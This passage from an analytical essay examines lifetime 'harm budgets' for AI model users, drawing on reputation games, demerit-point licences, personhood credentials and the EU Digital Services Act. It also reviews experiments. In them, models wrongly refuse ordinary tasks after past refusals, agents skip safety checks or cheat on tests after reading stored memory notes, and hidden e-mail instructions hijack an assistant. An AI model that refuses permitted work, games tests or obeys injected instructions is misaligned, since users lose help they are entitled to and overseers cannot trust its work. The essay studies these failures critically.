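The dues in Friedman and Resnick's game are much smaller, because they only need to outweigh the gain of 1 from cheating. If a tenth of the players leave each period, a cheat who returns can expect to lose about 1.1 in dues, while a newcomer's whole stay is still worth about 9.5. In this equilibrium, players with a spoiled record take a new identifier and accept the dues again. Probation can therefore discourage misuse by people who still have a good account, but it does little to stop people who have already lost theirs.

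If the person can still get some value R from the old account, a new account is worth opening only when A − R > C + P. Permanent refusal sets R to zero. In the example, degraded service worth 80 would leave only 20 to gain from a new account that costs 25, so the person would stay. A fraudster who wants only the functions that the assistant has removed would get no value from the degraded account and would leave anyway. Degraded service therefore reduces evasion mainly among people with ordinary needs.

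An entry fee would let a community trust newcomers fully from the start. If everyone is alike, the fee wastes nothing because it only moves money around. Friedman and Resnick show that it fails when people differ in wealth. In their example, a tenth of the players leave each period, and rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A whole stay is worth 10, so poor players won't pay more than that. To deter rich players from cheating, the fee must exceed 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, which would keep out the poor.

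Friedman and Resnick also mention a deposit that a player forfeits after breaking the rules, though it needs a central authority to judge violations. An AI company could be that authority. Poorer users would still find the deposit harder to afford, and a user falsely accused of a violation could lose money as well as access.

### What losing a licence does

*Point-record driving licence and road safety* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2007) analyses a limit that is much harder to escape. Drivers get points for each offence and lose their licence when they reach a threshold. In the basic version, they get it back after a period, with a clean record like a beginner's. *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information* (Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet, 2012) summarises this version.

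The threat of losing their licence makes normal drivers take care, because they want to go on driving. Reckless drivers ignore the threat, but they can do less damage once they are off the road. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2009) explains why fines cannot fully replace licence loss. Many offenders cannot pay a fine that matches the danger, drivers tend to escape very high fines, and people think it unfair if rich drivers can pay and carry on driving dangerously. In Bourgeon and Picard's model, the best policy combines the maximum fine with loss of the licence.

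Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, gives a compact version of the driver's decision, leaving aside the expiry of points:

$$W(p)=\max_e\Big\{\varphi(e)-q(e)F+\beta\big[q(e)W(p+1)+(1-q(e))W(p)\big]\Big\}$$

W(p) is the value of a licence with p points on it, and e is the driver's effort to drive safely. More effort makes driving slower or less enjoyable, which lowers φ(e), but it also lowers q(e), the probability of a penalty. This q is unrelated to the dues. F is the fine, and β is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Rearranging the formula shows that a penalised driver loses F + β[W(p) − W(p+1)], the fine plus the discounted fall in the licence's value.

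The loss from one extra charge grows as a user nears the limit. Suppose that losing access to an assistant is a loss of 100 to the user, that the user incurs one charge a year, and that each year of delay reduces the present value of the loss by 10%. If the limit is twelve charges away, an extra charge brings the loss of access forward from year twelve to year eleven, which raises its present value by 100 × (0.9¹¹ − 0.9¹²), or about 3. If only one charge is left, an extra charge brings the loss forward from next year to today, which raises its present value by 10. A lifetime budget therefore gives new users the least reason to take care.

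Pinquet and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, drivers' effort rises with the number of points if points never expire. Dionne and colleagues attribute the same result to Bourgeon and Picard's original model, but Chandler takes that model to assume that drivers behave the same at every point total. Chandler's data from Quebec show a strong effect, but only for drivers near the limit.

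If new accounts were easy to open, refusal would no longer incapacitate users who came back, and the threat of exhausting the budget would no longer deter them. If a new account comes with a full budget, it is worth W(0), the value of a clean record. A user whose own record is worth less than W(0) − C, where C is the cost of opening a new account, gains by abandoning the old account even before its budget runs out.

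Deterrence also works only if people can influence their charges. If charges come from a filter's false alarms, the only way to avoid them is to use the assistant less.

### Restoring the budget

Bourgeon and Picard ask whether drivers should be able to redeem points, have a probationary period, and lose their licence immediately for a very serious offence. According to Pinquet and colleagues, Bourgeon and Picard treat redemption partly as a screening device. Careful drivers find it easier than reckless ones to go a long time without an offence, so a rule that restores points after such a period helps separate the two groups.

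A reset after review could use the same kind of evidence, but a user under permanent refusal cannot produce any. The reviewer would have only the old record and the user's promises. After a period of degraded service, the reviewer could also judge some recent conduct, although months of harmless recipe questions would be weak evidence of how the person would use the restored functions.

A full, quick reset can also reward users for running out. Suppose one user stops after using 0.9 of a budget of 1, while another uses all of it and gets a full reset the next day. The careful user now has 0.1 left and the other has 1. In the basic licence model, the period without a licence offsets this reward. An assistant that restores the whole budget would likewise need to impose a wait or some other penalty, unless the reviewer finds that the charges were wrong, because a wait would then punish the user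 for the system's mistake.

Dionne and colleagues compare two ways of removing points. Under the rule common in Europe, all points disappear after a set period without offences. Drivers become more careful as that date approaches, because a new offence would restart the clock, but their incentive to be careful drops to its minimum once the record is clean. In Quebec, the points for each offence expire separately after two years. Drivers there become less careful gradually as old offences age, with no sudden change when points expire. Restoring a harm budget in portions would similarly avoid a sudden loss of caution, but users would wait longer for full service.

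France combines several of these measures. ONISR's *Demerit points system* (2019), a page from the French road safety observatory, explains that drivers who lose all 12 points must surrender their licence and wait six months before retaking the test. They return on a probationary licence with 6 points and gain more if they avoid offences that cost points, according to Service-Public's *Road Safety Awareness Course*, a French government page. For an assistant, this would mean a temporary refusal, a check, and then half the original budget with a chance to earn the rest. The French system deducts points only when an offence is established, usually when the driver pays the fine. An assistant that deducted from a user's budget as soon as a filter raised an alarm would be much stricter.

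A running total handles a single grave act poorly. In France, a driver loses at most 6 points for one offence and at most 8 for several committed together, so a driver with all 12 points cannot lose them in one stop. A harm budget could have the same gap. If an assistant estimates a 1% chance that a request will lead to a killing, the deduction may fit within a fresh budget. Waiting for a total makes sense when each offence is weak evidence about the person, but one detailed plan for an attack can be strong evidence. Such cases need a separate rule for immediate suspension and escalation to a human, regardless of the remaining budget.

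A restored budget can also shift harm from one kind to another. Benedettini and Nicita (2011), in *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, argue that drivers treat points as a budget they can use up. In Italy, drivers lost 5 points for not wearing a seat belt, the same as for speeding by 10 to 40 km/h, so a driver who buckled up could commit one more speeding offence for the same total loss of points. After Italy introduced points, seat-belt offences fell by 68%, while other offences changed little or not at all. Accidents fell by 10%, but each 1% drop in seat-belt offences was associated with a 0.18% rise in deaths and injuries among people outside the car. Fines for seat-belt offences rose steeply at the same time, so points may not explain the whole shift. For an assistant, separate budgets for different kinds of harm would prevent users from shifting harm between those categories in this way.

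### One budget for each person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is for an intermediary to give each person at most one identifier for each "arena", such as a group of support forums. Players then trust anyone who uses such an identifier and distrust everyone else. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without dues, and unlike a fee, it doesn't exclude the poor.

The intermediary doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope. A player writes a new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and whether that person has asked before, then signs the outside without seeing the pseudonym. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the player can later show as proof.

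*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea for an internet full of capable AI systems. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. An issuer, such as a government that already assigns tax numbers, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if services and issuers share their data. A service can use the credential to limit each person to one account and stop banned users from returning. This makes C, the cost of a new identity in the evasion condition, very large.

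Adler and colleagues, led in part by researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, identify four areas of risk: unequal access, free expression, the power of issuers and services, and attacks or errors. They argue that the alternatives to the credential may be worse for privacy, because institutions under pressure from fake accounts could demand legal identities and link them to everything a person does online. With a harm budget, though, the credential protects only part of a user's privacy, because the recorded conversations can reveal who the user is.

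People who lack the documents an issuer requires can be excluded. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, so that people could choose between government papers, biometrics and confirmation by people who know them. This would also keep any single issuer from becoming too powerful. But each issuer limits only its own credentials, so a person who qualified with five issuers could have five budgets, which is still far better than an unlimited number. If the credential were optional, people without one might have to accept a small starting budget, which would burden those who couldn't get a credential.

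Some early projects resemble this idea. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a particularly relevant implementation and the European Union's digital wallets as a related project. They suggest building on documents such as digital driving licences and call for pilots before wide adoption.

If a single lifetime credential made permanent refusal effective, it would also make mistaken refusals harder to escape. A wrongly banned person could no longer start again with a new account, and someone who stole a credential and used up its harm budget would end the owner's access too. Reliable review would therefore matter more than it does now.

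Even then, a person who had exhausted the budget with one assistant could go to a competitor and start with a full one, because the pseudonyms at the two services are unlinkable. A single harm budget across all assistants would prevent this, but it involves a trade-off that Friedman and Resnick describe in general terms. A broader arena makes people more accountable, but it also connects activities that they want to keep apart. With a shared budget, harm that one company wrongly counted against a person could also reduce that person's access everywhere.

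## Users who run out through no fault of their own

Someone can exhaust a harm budget without misusing the assistant. The simplest cause is a false charge, where a filter mistakes a harmless message for a harmful one. Such mistakes happen, as Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans on appeal in the second half of 2025. People who send more messages or work on sensitive subjects collect more false charges. A nurse asking about overdoses and a novelist planning a fictional poisoning use much the same words as someone with bad intentions.

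Users can also lose budget when the harm estimate is accurate but they are not to blame for the harm. Advice on skipping meals carries little risk for most people but a great deal for someone with an eating disorder, so a correct estimate would take more from that person's budget for the same answer. The assistant's mistakes can also reduce a user's budget. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* investigation in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable user's delusions and encouraged the user to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine. A budget that counted harm to the user would have fallen quickly, largely because of what ChatGPT wrote.

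Other people can use up the budget too. A relative may share the account, or a thief may have the password. An e-mail can also contain hidden instructions that lead the assistant to do something harmful while summarising it, and the harm would count against the person who asked for the summary.

### How false charges add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 10 units, each false charge takes 1 unit, and the filter makes one false charge per 10,000 messages. Someone who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 a year and loses 0.73 units, so the budget lasts about 13.7 years on average. At 200 messages a day, it lasts about 1.4 years. A nurse who sends 20 messages a day, but whose questions trigger false charges ten times as often, also runs out after about 1.4 years.

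Some people run out much sooner than the average. If false charges occur independently, the number N in a given period follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(N=k)=\frac{e^{-m}\,m^k}{k!}$$

Here m is the average number of false charges for that period and k is any possible count. The heavy user averages 7.3 false charges a year and so has about a 20% chance of reaching 10 within the first year. The light user takes ten years to send as many messages, and so has the same chance of running out within ten years.

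If every charge expires after a year, the light user has about a 6 in a billion chance of getting 10 or more false charges in one year. The heavy user's chance is still 20% in any one year, and their chance of running out at some point over five years is at least 67%.

False charges may also come in clusters. If a filter wrongly flags a nurse's question about an overdose, it may wrongly flag the next nine questions about the same patient, and the whole budget could be gone in one evening. Charging once per conversation instead of once per message would prevent this.

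If charges never expire, a larger budget only delays running out for people who keep getting false charges. With a budget of 100, the heavy user would run out after 13.7 years.

Reaching the limit can therefore be poor evidence of misuse. A service with a million users might have 10,000 faultless heavy users and 1,000 fraudsters who reach the limit every year. Even if charges expired after a year, about 2,000 of the heavy users would also reach it each year, so two-thirds of the people who ran out would have done nothing wrong.

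### Draining a budget that others depend on

When several parties share a budget, one of them can use it up for the rest. The best-studied case is advertising. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate privacy budgets for each advertiser, as in Cookie Monster, can understate what an advertiser learns, even if advertisers do not work together. One advertiser's results can influence which ads people see next, and other advertisers then measure what those people do. *Big Bird* therefore recommends enforcing a budget shared by all advertisers.

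An attacker can use up a budget that advertisers share by registering many web addresses, which are cheap. In the paper's tests, the limit is 1 for each advertiser and 8 for all of them together, so eight fake advertisers are enough. They may need only one visit from the user, since a malicious site can send the browser through all eight addresses automatically. An honest shop that the user visits later then gets empty reports, although it used none of the budget.

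The researchers' defence, Big Bird, limits how much of the shared budget any one site can use. One quota applies to sites that show ads and another to sites where people buy things. Measuring an ad uses up privacy budget only if the user saw it on one site and then bought something on another, so an attacker needs quota on both kinds of site. Each deliberate user action, such as a click, can activate quotas for only two or three sites. To drain much of the budget, the attacker has to attract real people and get them to act, which is much harder than registering web addresses.

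The researchers added simulated attacks to records of real advertising traffic. Without an attack, the median error in honest advertisers' statistics was 5.2%. An attack raised it to 48.5% when the shared budget had no protection, but only to 5.5% with Big Bird. An attacker who knew the remaining quotas on every device could still push the error to 28.6%. The method is now part of a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium.

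The quota for sites that show ads can be too small or too large. At a quarter of its default size, the median error rose to 14.0% even without an attack, because honest sites ran out of quota. At two and a half times the default, the simulated attack caused an error of about 20%.

A business that offers its customers a chatbot would face a similar attack if one harm budget covered the whole business. A hostile visitor could send forbidden requests until the budget was gone, and every other customer would lose the chatbot. If the business has a budget of 100 and no visitor can use more than 2, the attacker needs 50 identities. That limit may still be too weak for a lifetime budget. Big Bird sets a new budget for each period, such as a week, but a lifetime budget is never refilled, so an attacker who brought one new identity a week would empty it in 50 weeks.

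Quotas do little to protect the owner of a stolen account, because the thief looks like the owner. The company can restore the lost budget only after the owner shows that someone else used it.

### When a limit needs fault

Norway's two gambling monopolies cap each customer's losses at 20,000 kroner a month (Langeland, Johnsen and colleagues, 2022, *One size does not fit all*). Nobody has to show that the gambler did anything wrong, because the limit is there to protect the gambler, and losing the rent money hurts just as much when the cause is bad luck. For the same reason, a harm budget that protects the user can apply regardless of fault. If conversations with an assistant are feeding someone's delusions, that is reason enough to stop those conversations, whoever is to blame.

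This argument justifies only measures that protect the person. It fails if locking them out does more harm than it prevents. If conversations about conspiracies have become dangerous for them, the argument doesn't justify refusing to help with a tax form.

Some people will also object that adults should decide for themselves which risks to take. Langeland and colleagues describe the same dispute in gambling policy. The Reno model relies on informed choice and measures that intrude as little as possible, while supporters of the public health model typically favour mandatory limits for everyone. Critics say the Reno model benefits gambling companies. An AI company that earns more from heavy use would have a similar interest in leaving the choice to its users.

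A penalty needs more justification because it treats the person as a wrongdoer and aims to change their behaviour. False charges against the budget cannot deter misuse, and they may stop a nurse from asking about overdoses, which could harm patients. A penalty should therefore depend on conduct that the person chose or could reasonably have avoided.

Protecting others can justify suspending a blameless person's account, but punishment can't. If a thief is sending scam letters from a stolen account, the company should suspend it at once, because the victims need protection whether or not the owner is at fault. That reason no longer applies once the owner has regained control. Permanent refusal could then be justified only as a penalty, which the owner has done nothing to deserve.

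A blameless user can also remain dangerous, for instance if they use the assistant to write threats during a long psychotic episode. Protecting the recipients can justify a long restriction. But the user is then restricted for other people's benefit, which is a good reason to give them something in return, such as human help with the tasks they can no longer do.

Requiring fault leaves victims unprotected whenever a reviewer accepts a false excuse. Intent is hard to infer from text, and a fraudster can always claim to be writing a novel. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do to the user or to victims. A two-day suspension while someone investigates does little harm to most innocent users, so it can rest on much weaker evidence than a permanent ban.

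### Ways to protect blameless users

The most direct remedy is to charge a user's budget only when the user is at fault. If a reviewer checks each charge before it counts and catches nine out of ten false ones, the heavy user's budget lasts 13.7 years instead of 1.4, and the light user's lasts 137. But company staff would read many more private conversations. The budget would also no longer limit harm from the assistant's own mistakes, so the company would need to count those separately.

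The assistant could treat heavy and light users alike by adding 1/5,000 of a unit to the budget with every message. Both have one false charge per 10,000 messages, so false charges would take only half of the added budget on average. If unused budget can accumulate, the chance that a faultless user ever runs out is below 1 in 100,000, according to a standard bound from insurance mathematics.

Under this rule, a fraudster could have a script send 50,000 harmless messages to earn 10 more units for misuse, and total harm would have no ceiling. The rule would also barely help the nurse, who loses budget five times as fast as harmless messages restore it and would run out after about 1.7 years instead of 1.4.

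The nurse would do better with a personal budget, such as a larger allowance for people who can prove their profession. Langeland and colleagues provide some evidence for personal limits in gambling. They combined three surveys of the Norwegian population and divided the 14,630 gamblers in them into four income groups. For each group, they looked for the yearly spending cut-off that best identified people with gambling problems without flagging too many others.

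The cut-off was lowest for the lowest-income group and highest for the highest-income group. It rose steadily with income when the researchers counted people at moderate risk as well as problem gamblers, but the two middle groups did not follow this pattern when only problem gamblers were counted.

Survey respondents reported their own spending only once, so the study does not show that income-based limits would reduce harm. Only 176 people in the sample were problem gamblers, which leaves few in each income group. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper also produced very different limits, from 260 kroner a year in Germany to 478 kroner a month in Canada, even though money is much easier to count than harm from a conversation.

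An assistant that set personal limits could hurt the people those limits are supposed to protect. A lower limit makes sense for poorer gamblers because they can afford to lose less. By the same reasoning, someone with a mental illness would get a smaller harm budget and run out sooner. But that person may depend on the assistant more than others do, whereas few people need anything from a betting site. A smaller budget is defensible only if running out brings more help, such as contact with a human, instead of a refusal.

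The company would also need to know about the illness. Langeland and colleagues note that ethnic minorities and people with certain earlier diagnoses are particularly vulnerable to gambling problems, but that some of these characteristics are not an ethical basis for setting different limits.

Faster expiry needs no personal information. If charges expire after three months instead of a year, the faultless heavy user's chance of reaching 10 in any three months is about 1 in 46,000. But someone who deliberately misuses the assistant could then use 9 units every three months without running out, which is 36 a year instead of the 9 possible with yearly expiry.

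Review takes less work if charges accumulate automatically and a person checks them all before exhaustion takes effect. The faultless heavy user would then need one review of ten charges about every 1.4 years. If the reviewer again catches nine out of ten false charges, the user gets back about 9 units each time.

### European rules on suspensions

The European Union's Digital Services Act already contains several of these ideas. Under Article 23, in the text published by the Council of the EU, online platforms must suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for "a reasonable period of time". The platform has to assess each case individually. It must consider at least:

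- how many illegal items the user provided within a given time frame
- what share of all the user's items they made up
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the user intended, if the platform can tell.

The platform's terms must also give examples of what it considers when it decides how long a suspension should last.

Considering the share of a user's messages that draw charges would help the faultless heavy user, whose 7.3 false charges a year come from 73,000 messages. A lifetime total that leads to permanent refusal fits Article 23 poorly, because the total has no time frame and the refusal never ends. But the Act does not rule out permanent bans. Article 20 lets users complain when a platform terminates their account for violating its terms, which presupposes that platforms may do so.

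Users have at least six months to make such a complaint, electronically and free of charge. If the complaint shows that their conduct did not warrant the measure, the platform must reverse the measure without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform cannot rely on automated systems alone. Neither article expressly requires a human to make the original decision, so a filter might lock out an innocent user, who would then have to complain before any person looked at the case.

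Complaining about an exhausted harm budget could be very difficult. The light user who runs out after 13.7 years would have to contest ten charges, some perhaps more than a decade old, from conversations they have forgotten. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to explain a suspension. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision and any use of automated tools, but it can come as late as the day the suspension starts. Telling users about each charge when it is made would give them a much better chance to correct mistakes.

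These rights may not apply to ordinary conversations with an assistant. Articles 20 and 23 cover online platforms, which the Act defines as hosting services that disseminate information to the public at a user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that users' prompts currently fall outside this definition because ChatGPT does not make them public. Custom versions of ChatGPT that users publish for others fall within it. Someone suspended for illegal material in a published custom version could therefore rely on both articles, but someone whose budget ran out in private chats probably could not. Both articles also exempt micro and small companies unless the platform is very large.

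Article 17 may apply more broadly. Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT a hosting service for the prompts it stores, although they cite scholars who reject that label because the model produces the text, rather than the user.

ChatGPT's new legal status does not settle whether Articles 20 and 23 of the Digital Services Act apply to it. The European Commission designated it a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. But Articles 20 and 23 apply to platforms, not search engines. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation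 Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

The companies' reports leave it unclear how the EU Digital Services Act applies to private chats. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ChatGPT chat interface among the services it covers and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so its suspension figures do not show how many people lost access.

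## Experiments on models that carry a history of refusals and flags

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including earlier messages and any stored notes about the user. So a record of past refusals can change how an assistant treats someone long before the harm budget runs out, even without a rule requiring it. Experiments on this effect use scripted users and mostly cover single sessions.

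### Ordinary requests after a run of refusals

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested seven models as agents that operate software tools, such as a bank account or an e-mail inbox. They began conversations with up to 20 harmful requests, such as an order to transfer all the user's money to a suspicious account, each followed by a short scripted refusal. Then they gave the model ordinary tasks and counted how many it wrongly refused.

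| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B turned down about one legitimate task in seven, while Qwen3-30B turned down fewer than one in a hundred. In both Llama models, most of the increase came within the first five refusals. A user with a bad record could thus get worse service without anyone having decided on it. If the company also deducted from the budget for every refusal, each refusal would use up budget and make the next one more likely. Deducting the estimated harm of the request instead avoids that feedback loop.

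With 20 scripted refusals in its history, Qwen3-30B's share of safe responses fell from 63% to 22% on AgentHarm, a set of 176 explicitly harmful tasks. Gemma4-4B also became less safe, while the other five models became safer. Sun and colleagues suspect that the scripted refusals confused the two models because those refusals differ from what the models would write themselves. The refusals also made models worse at using tools. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 20 percentage points on one test of whether it called the right tool correctly.

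After 20 routine tasks, all seven models handled harmful requests more safely than at the start of a session. The share of safe responses rose from 5.7% to 57.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 91.8% in Gemma4-26B, and the models used tools about as well as before. Models are therefore least safe on the first request of a session. This weakness is present whenever anyone starts a new chat, including a banned user who has opened a new account. Wiping a user's history after a successful appeal would also remove the protective effect of ordinary use along with the refusals.

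Compared with a history of empty turns, a history with only the requests for routine tasks raised safety by 17 points on average, and one with only the model's answers raised it by 8.

All the refused requests in this experiment were harmful, so it does not show how a model would treat a nurse whose earlier requests were repeatedly flagged by mistake. Real histories also mix refusals with ordinary work, and 20 refusals in one sitting may affect a model differently from 20 spread over ten years.

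### Refusals in one long conversation

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) looks for a build-up of refusals in one 86-turn Korean dialogue with an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed the market for AI hiring start-ups in detail but declined to judge its own provider, citing a lack of internal documents. When Lee pointed out the difference, the model conceded that its behaviour looked inconsistent from outside.

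Lee suggests that earlier refusals add to the pressure for later ones, and writes the raw tendency to refuse as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A-C)}}$$

Here A is the pressure from safety rules and from the conversation so far, C is the model's ability to do the task, and β sets how sharply the tendency responds to the difference between A and C. When A equals C, the tendency is 50%. Lee treats A and C as aids to interpretation and does not measure them.

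The dialogue is weak evidence that refusals cause further refusals. The questions the model declined were about a different subject from the ones it answered, so the subject alone could explain the pattern. Lee also chose material in which refusals had hardened over time, and pressed the model on its contradictions. A proper test would ask the model the same question at different points in a conversation, as Sun and colleagues did with their harmful requests.

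### Memories that spread to other tasks

A lifetime budget has to carry information from one session to the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents do this with notes they write themselves. The agent completed a harmless task and wrote a note about it. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a different kind of task and compared the agent's behaviour with that of an agent without memory.

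In one experiment, a scripted user told the agent during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The later tasks had much higher stakes, and a check would have revealed a problem. Without memory, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check in less than 1% of runs. With notes from the earlier chore, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, although all the notes came from coding.

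Part of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, typically because the agents turned a request about one chore into a standing rule. But an accurate record does not prevent the problem, since full transcripts of the original chore also raised the rate of skipped checks, to between 10% and 60%.

A second experiment is closer to the case of a user with a bad record, because the memories made models harsher. In them, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, that happened because someone had let errors through, and was frustrated at getting reassurance instead of correction. Opus 4.7 later reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Memories of users asking for kindness after a painful event had the opposite effect, and Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions,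 up from 22.0%.

In a third experiment, agents had spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests. They then faced coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so agents could pass them only by cheating. Memory of those sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar distortions in 18 models given invented memories about a user. For the median model, memories from one area of life distorted answers about another in 53% of cases. In separate cases that tested whether models would bend an answer to suit the user's stored beliefs or identity, the median failure rate was 97%. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so ordinary conversations should go wrong much less often.

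None of these memories recorded a refusal or a violation, but a note about a phishing e-mail could plausibly make an assistant suspicious of the same person's job application. The safest design may be to keep the record outside the model's view and have separate software enforce the limit. If the model needs the remaining balance to plan, it could receive only the number, though nobody in these experiments tested whether a number affects unrelated requests less than a note does.

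Liang and colleagues also found that the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how unsafely an agent acted on it. A reviewer who restores someone's budget therefore cannot tell from reading the notes whether they will keep affecting the assistant's answers. Deleting the notes, or comparing answers with and without them, would be more reliable.

### Adding up risk across a conversation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a running score for what they call conversational risk accumulation, where individually acceptable messages combine into something harmful. With their default weights, the score after turn t is

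$$\mathrm{CRA}(t)=0.35\,S_1(t)+0.45\,S_2(t)+0.20\,S_3(t)$$

S₁ measures how far the conversation has drifted from its original purpose. S₂ measures how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed about particular people, organisations or places. S₃ rises when the assistant refuses less often than it did earlier in the conversation. The researchers scale each signal from 0 to 1. If the three signals were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the score would be 0.07 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.44, just below their default warning level of 0.45. Unlike accumulated charges, this score can fall, for example when the user returns to the original subject.

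The weighted sum performed badly. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations with eight user messages each, half of which built up to something harmful while the other half covered similar topics harmlessly. Given one conversation of each kind, the sum scored the harmful one higher only 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. It did worst on conversations that pieced together a profile of a private person. It rated harmless chats about Marie Curie, which mention many names and places, as riskier than the harmful chats.

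A small neural network trained on the same signals and a few others did much better. Its most stable version ranked pairs correctly 91.9% of the time, and it did equally well when a language model had reworded the conversations. On the reworded set, it flagged 17.5% of the harmless conversations. The researchers also tested it on attacks written by people and harmless chats from real users. At a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, it flagged 15.3% of the harmless chats, which would be about 56 false flags a year for someone who has one such chat a day.

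These rates depend heavily on the threshold. On 1,000 real harmless conversations, a version trained on five kinds of threat flagged every conversation at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues chose the higher value using the same 1,000 conversations, so the zero rate is weak evidence of how the model would treat new users. They also report that detection of harmful conversations rose from 90% to 100% at the higher threshold. Raising the threshold on a fixed set of scores cannot increase detection, so the 90% may be the target they set, not a measured result.

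The network also did poorly on kinds of threats missing from its training. When the researchers left out one kind at a time, it ranked pairs correctly 64.7% of the time on average. For harmful requests that users had split into innocent-looking pieces, the figure was only 25.9%, worse than guessing. A harm budget based on such a score would repeatedly count harm against some harmless users and miss people who invented a new method.

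### What to do above the threshold

Mishra and colleagues recommend that once the score passes the threshold, the system first warn the user and ask what they are trying to do. It would then add obstacles, such as extra confirmations or a stronger login check, before switching to a more cautious model or stricter instructions. If the risk persists, it would end the session and keep a record for auditors. Like CASEL's checks on individual actions, most of these steps let the user continue. The researchers did not test whether any of the steps reduces harm.

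Sun and colleagues tested an instruction to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests, though not as a response to a user's record. On the first request of a session, the instruction raised the share of safe responses from 23.6% to 60.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 5.7% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Stricter instructions are therefore an unreliable form of degraded service unless the company has tested them on the model it uses.

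They also trained a more cautious version of Qwen3-4B on examples that mixed refusals with legitimate tool use. Its share of safe responses to first requests rose from 44.1% to 91.4%, but its success rate on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64% to 17%. A user moved to such a model could lose most of its usefulness as an agent, even for harmless work. Removing only the tools they had misused might preserve more of that usefulness.

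No experiment described here applied permanent refusal, degraded service, a reset or escalation to people whose budget had run out. The experiments used scripted users, who do not suffer when they lose access and do not open second accounts to get around a lock-out, so the results could not show either problem.

### How a refusal addresses the user

A person who has exhausted a harm budget will learn of it through a message, and the wording of that message can do harm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, law or the harm the request could do, 23% gave no reason, only 6% cited the system's own rules, and 1% claimed the model was unable to help.

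Li and colleagues draw on research into how people refuse one another. A refusal on moral grounds blames the person who asked, while one that cites rules places responsibility on the system. If false charges used up someone's budget, telling them they have reached a limit would be accurate, but a moral rebuke would accuse them of something they didn't do.

Refusals in self-harm cases showed the most empathy and the fewest judgements of any category, but about 40% still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people with suicidal thoughts may already feel intense shame, and that clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that the user see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that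 such advice, though sympathetic, can come across as a diagnosis and provoke the user.

The study analysed texts and did not measure how readers reacted to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did most of the labelling, and its labels for whether a refusal condemned the request matched human labels in 91% of 77 test cases.

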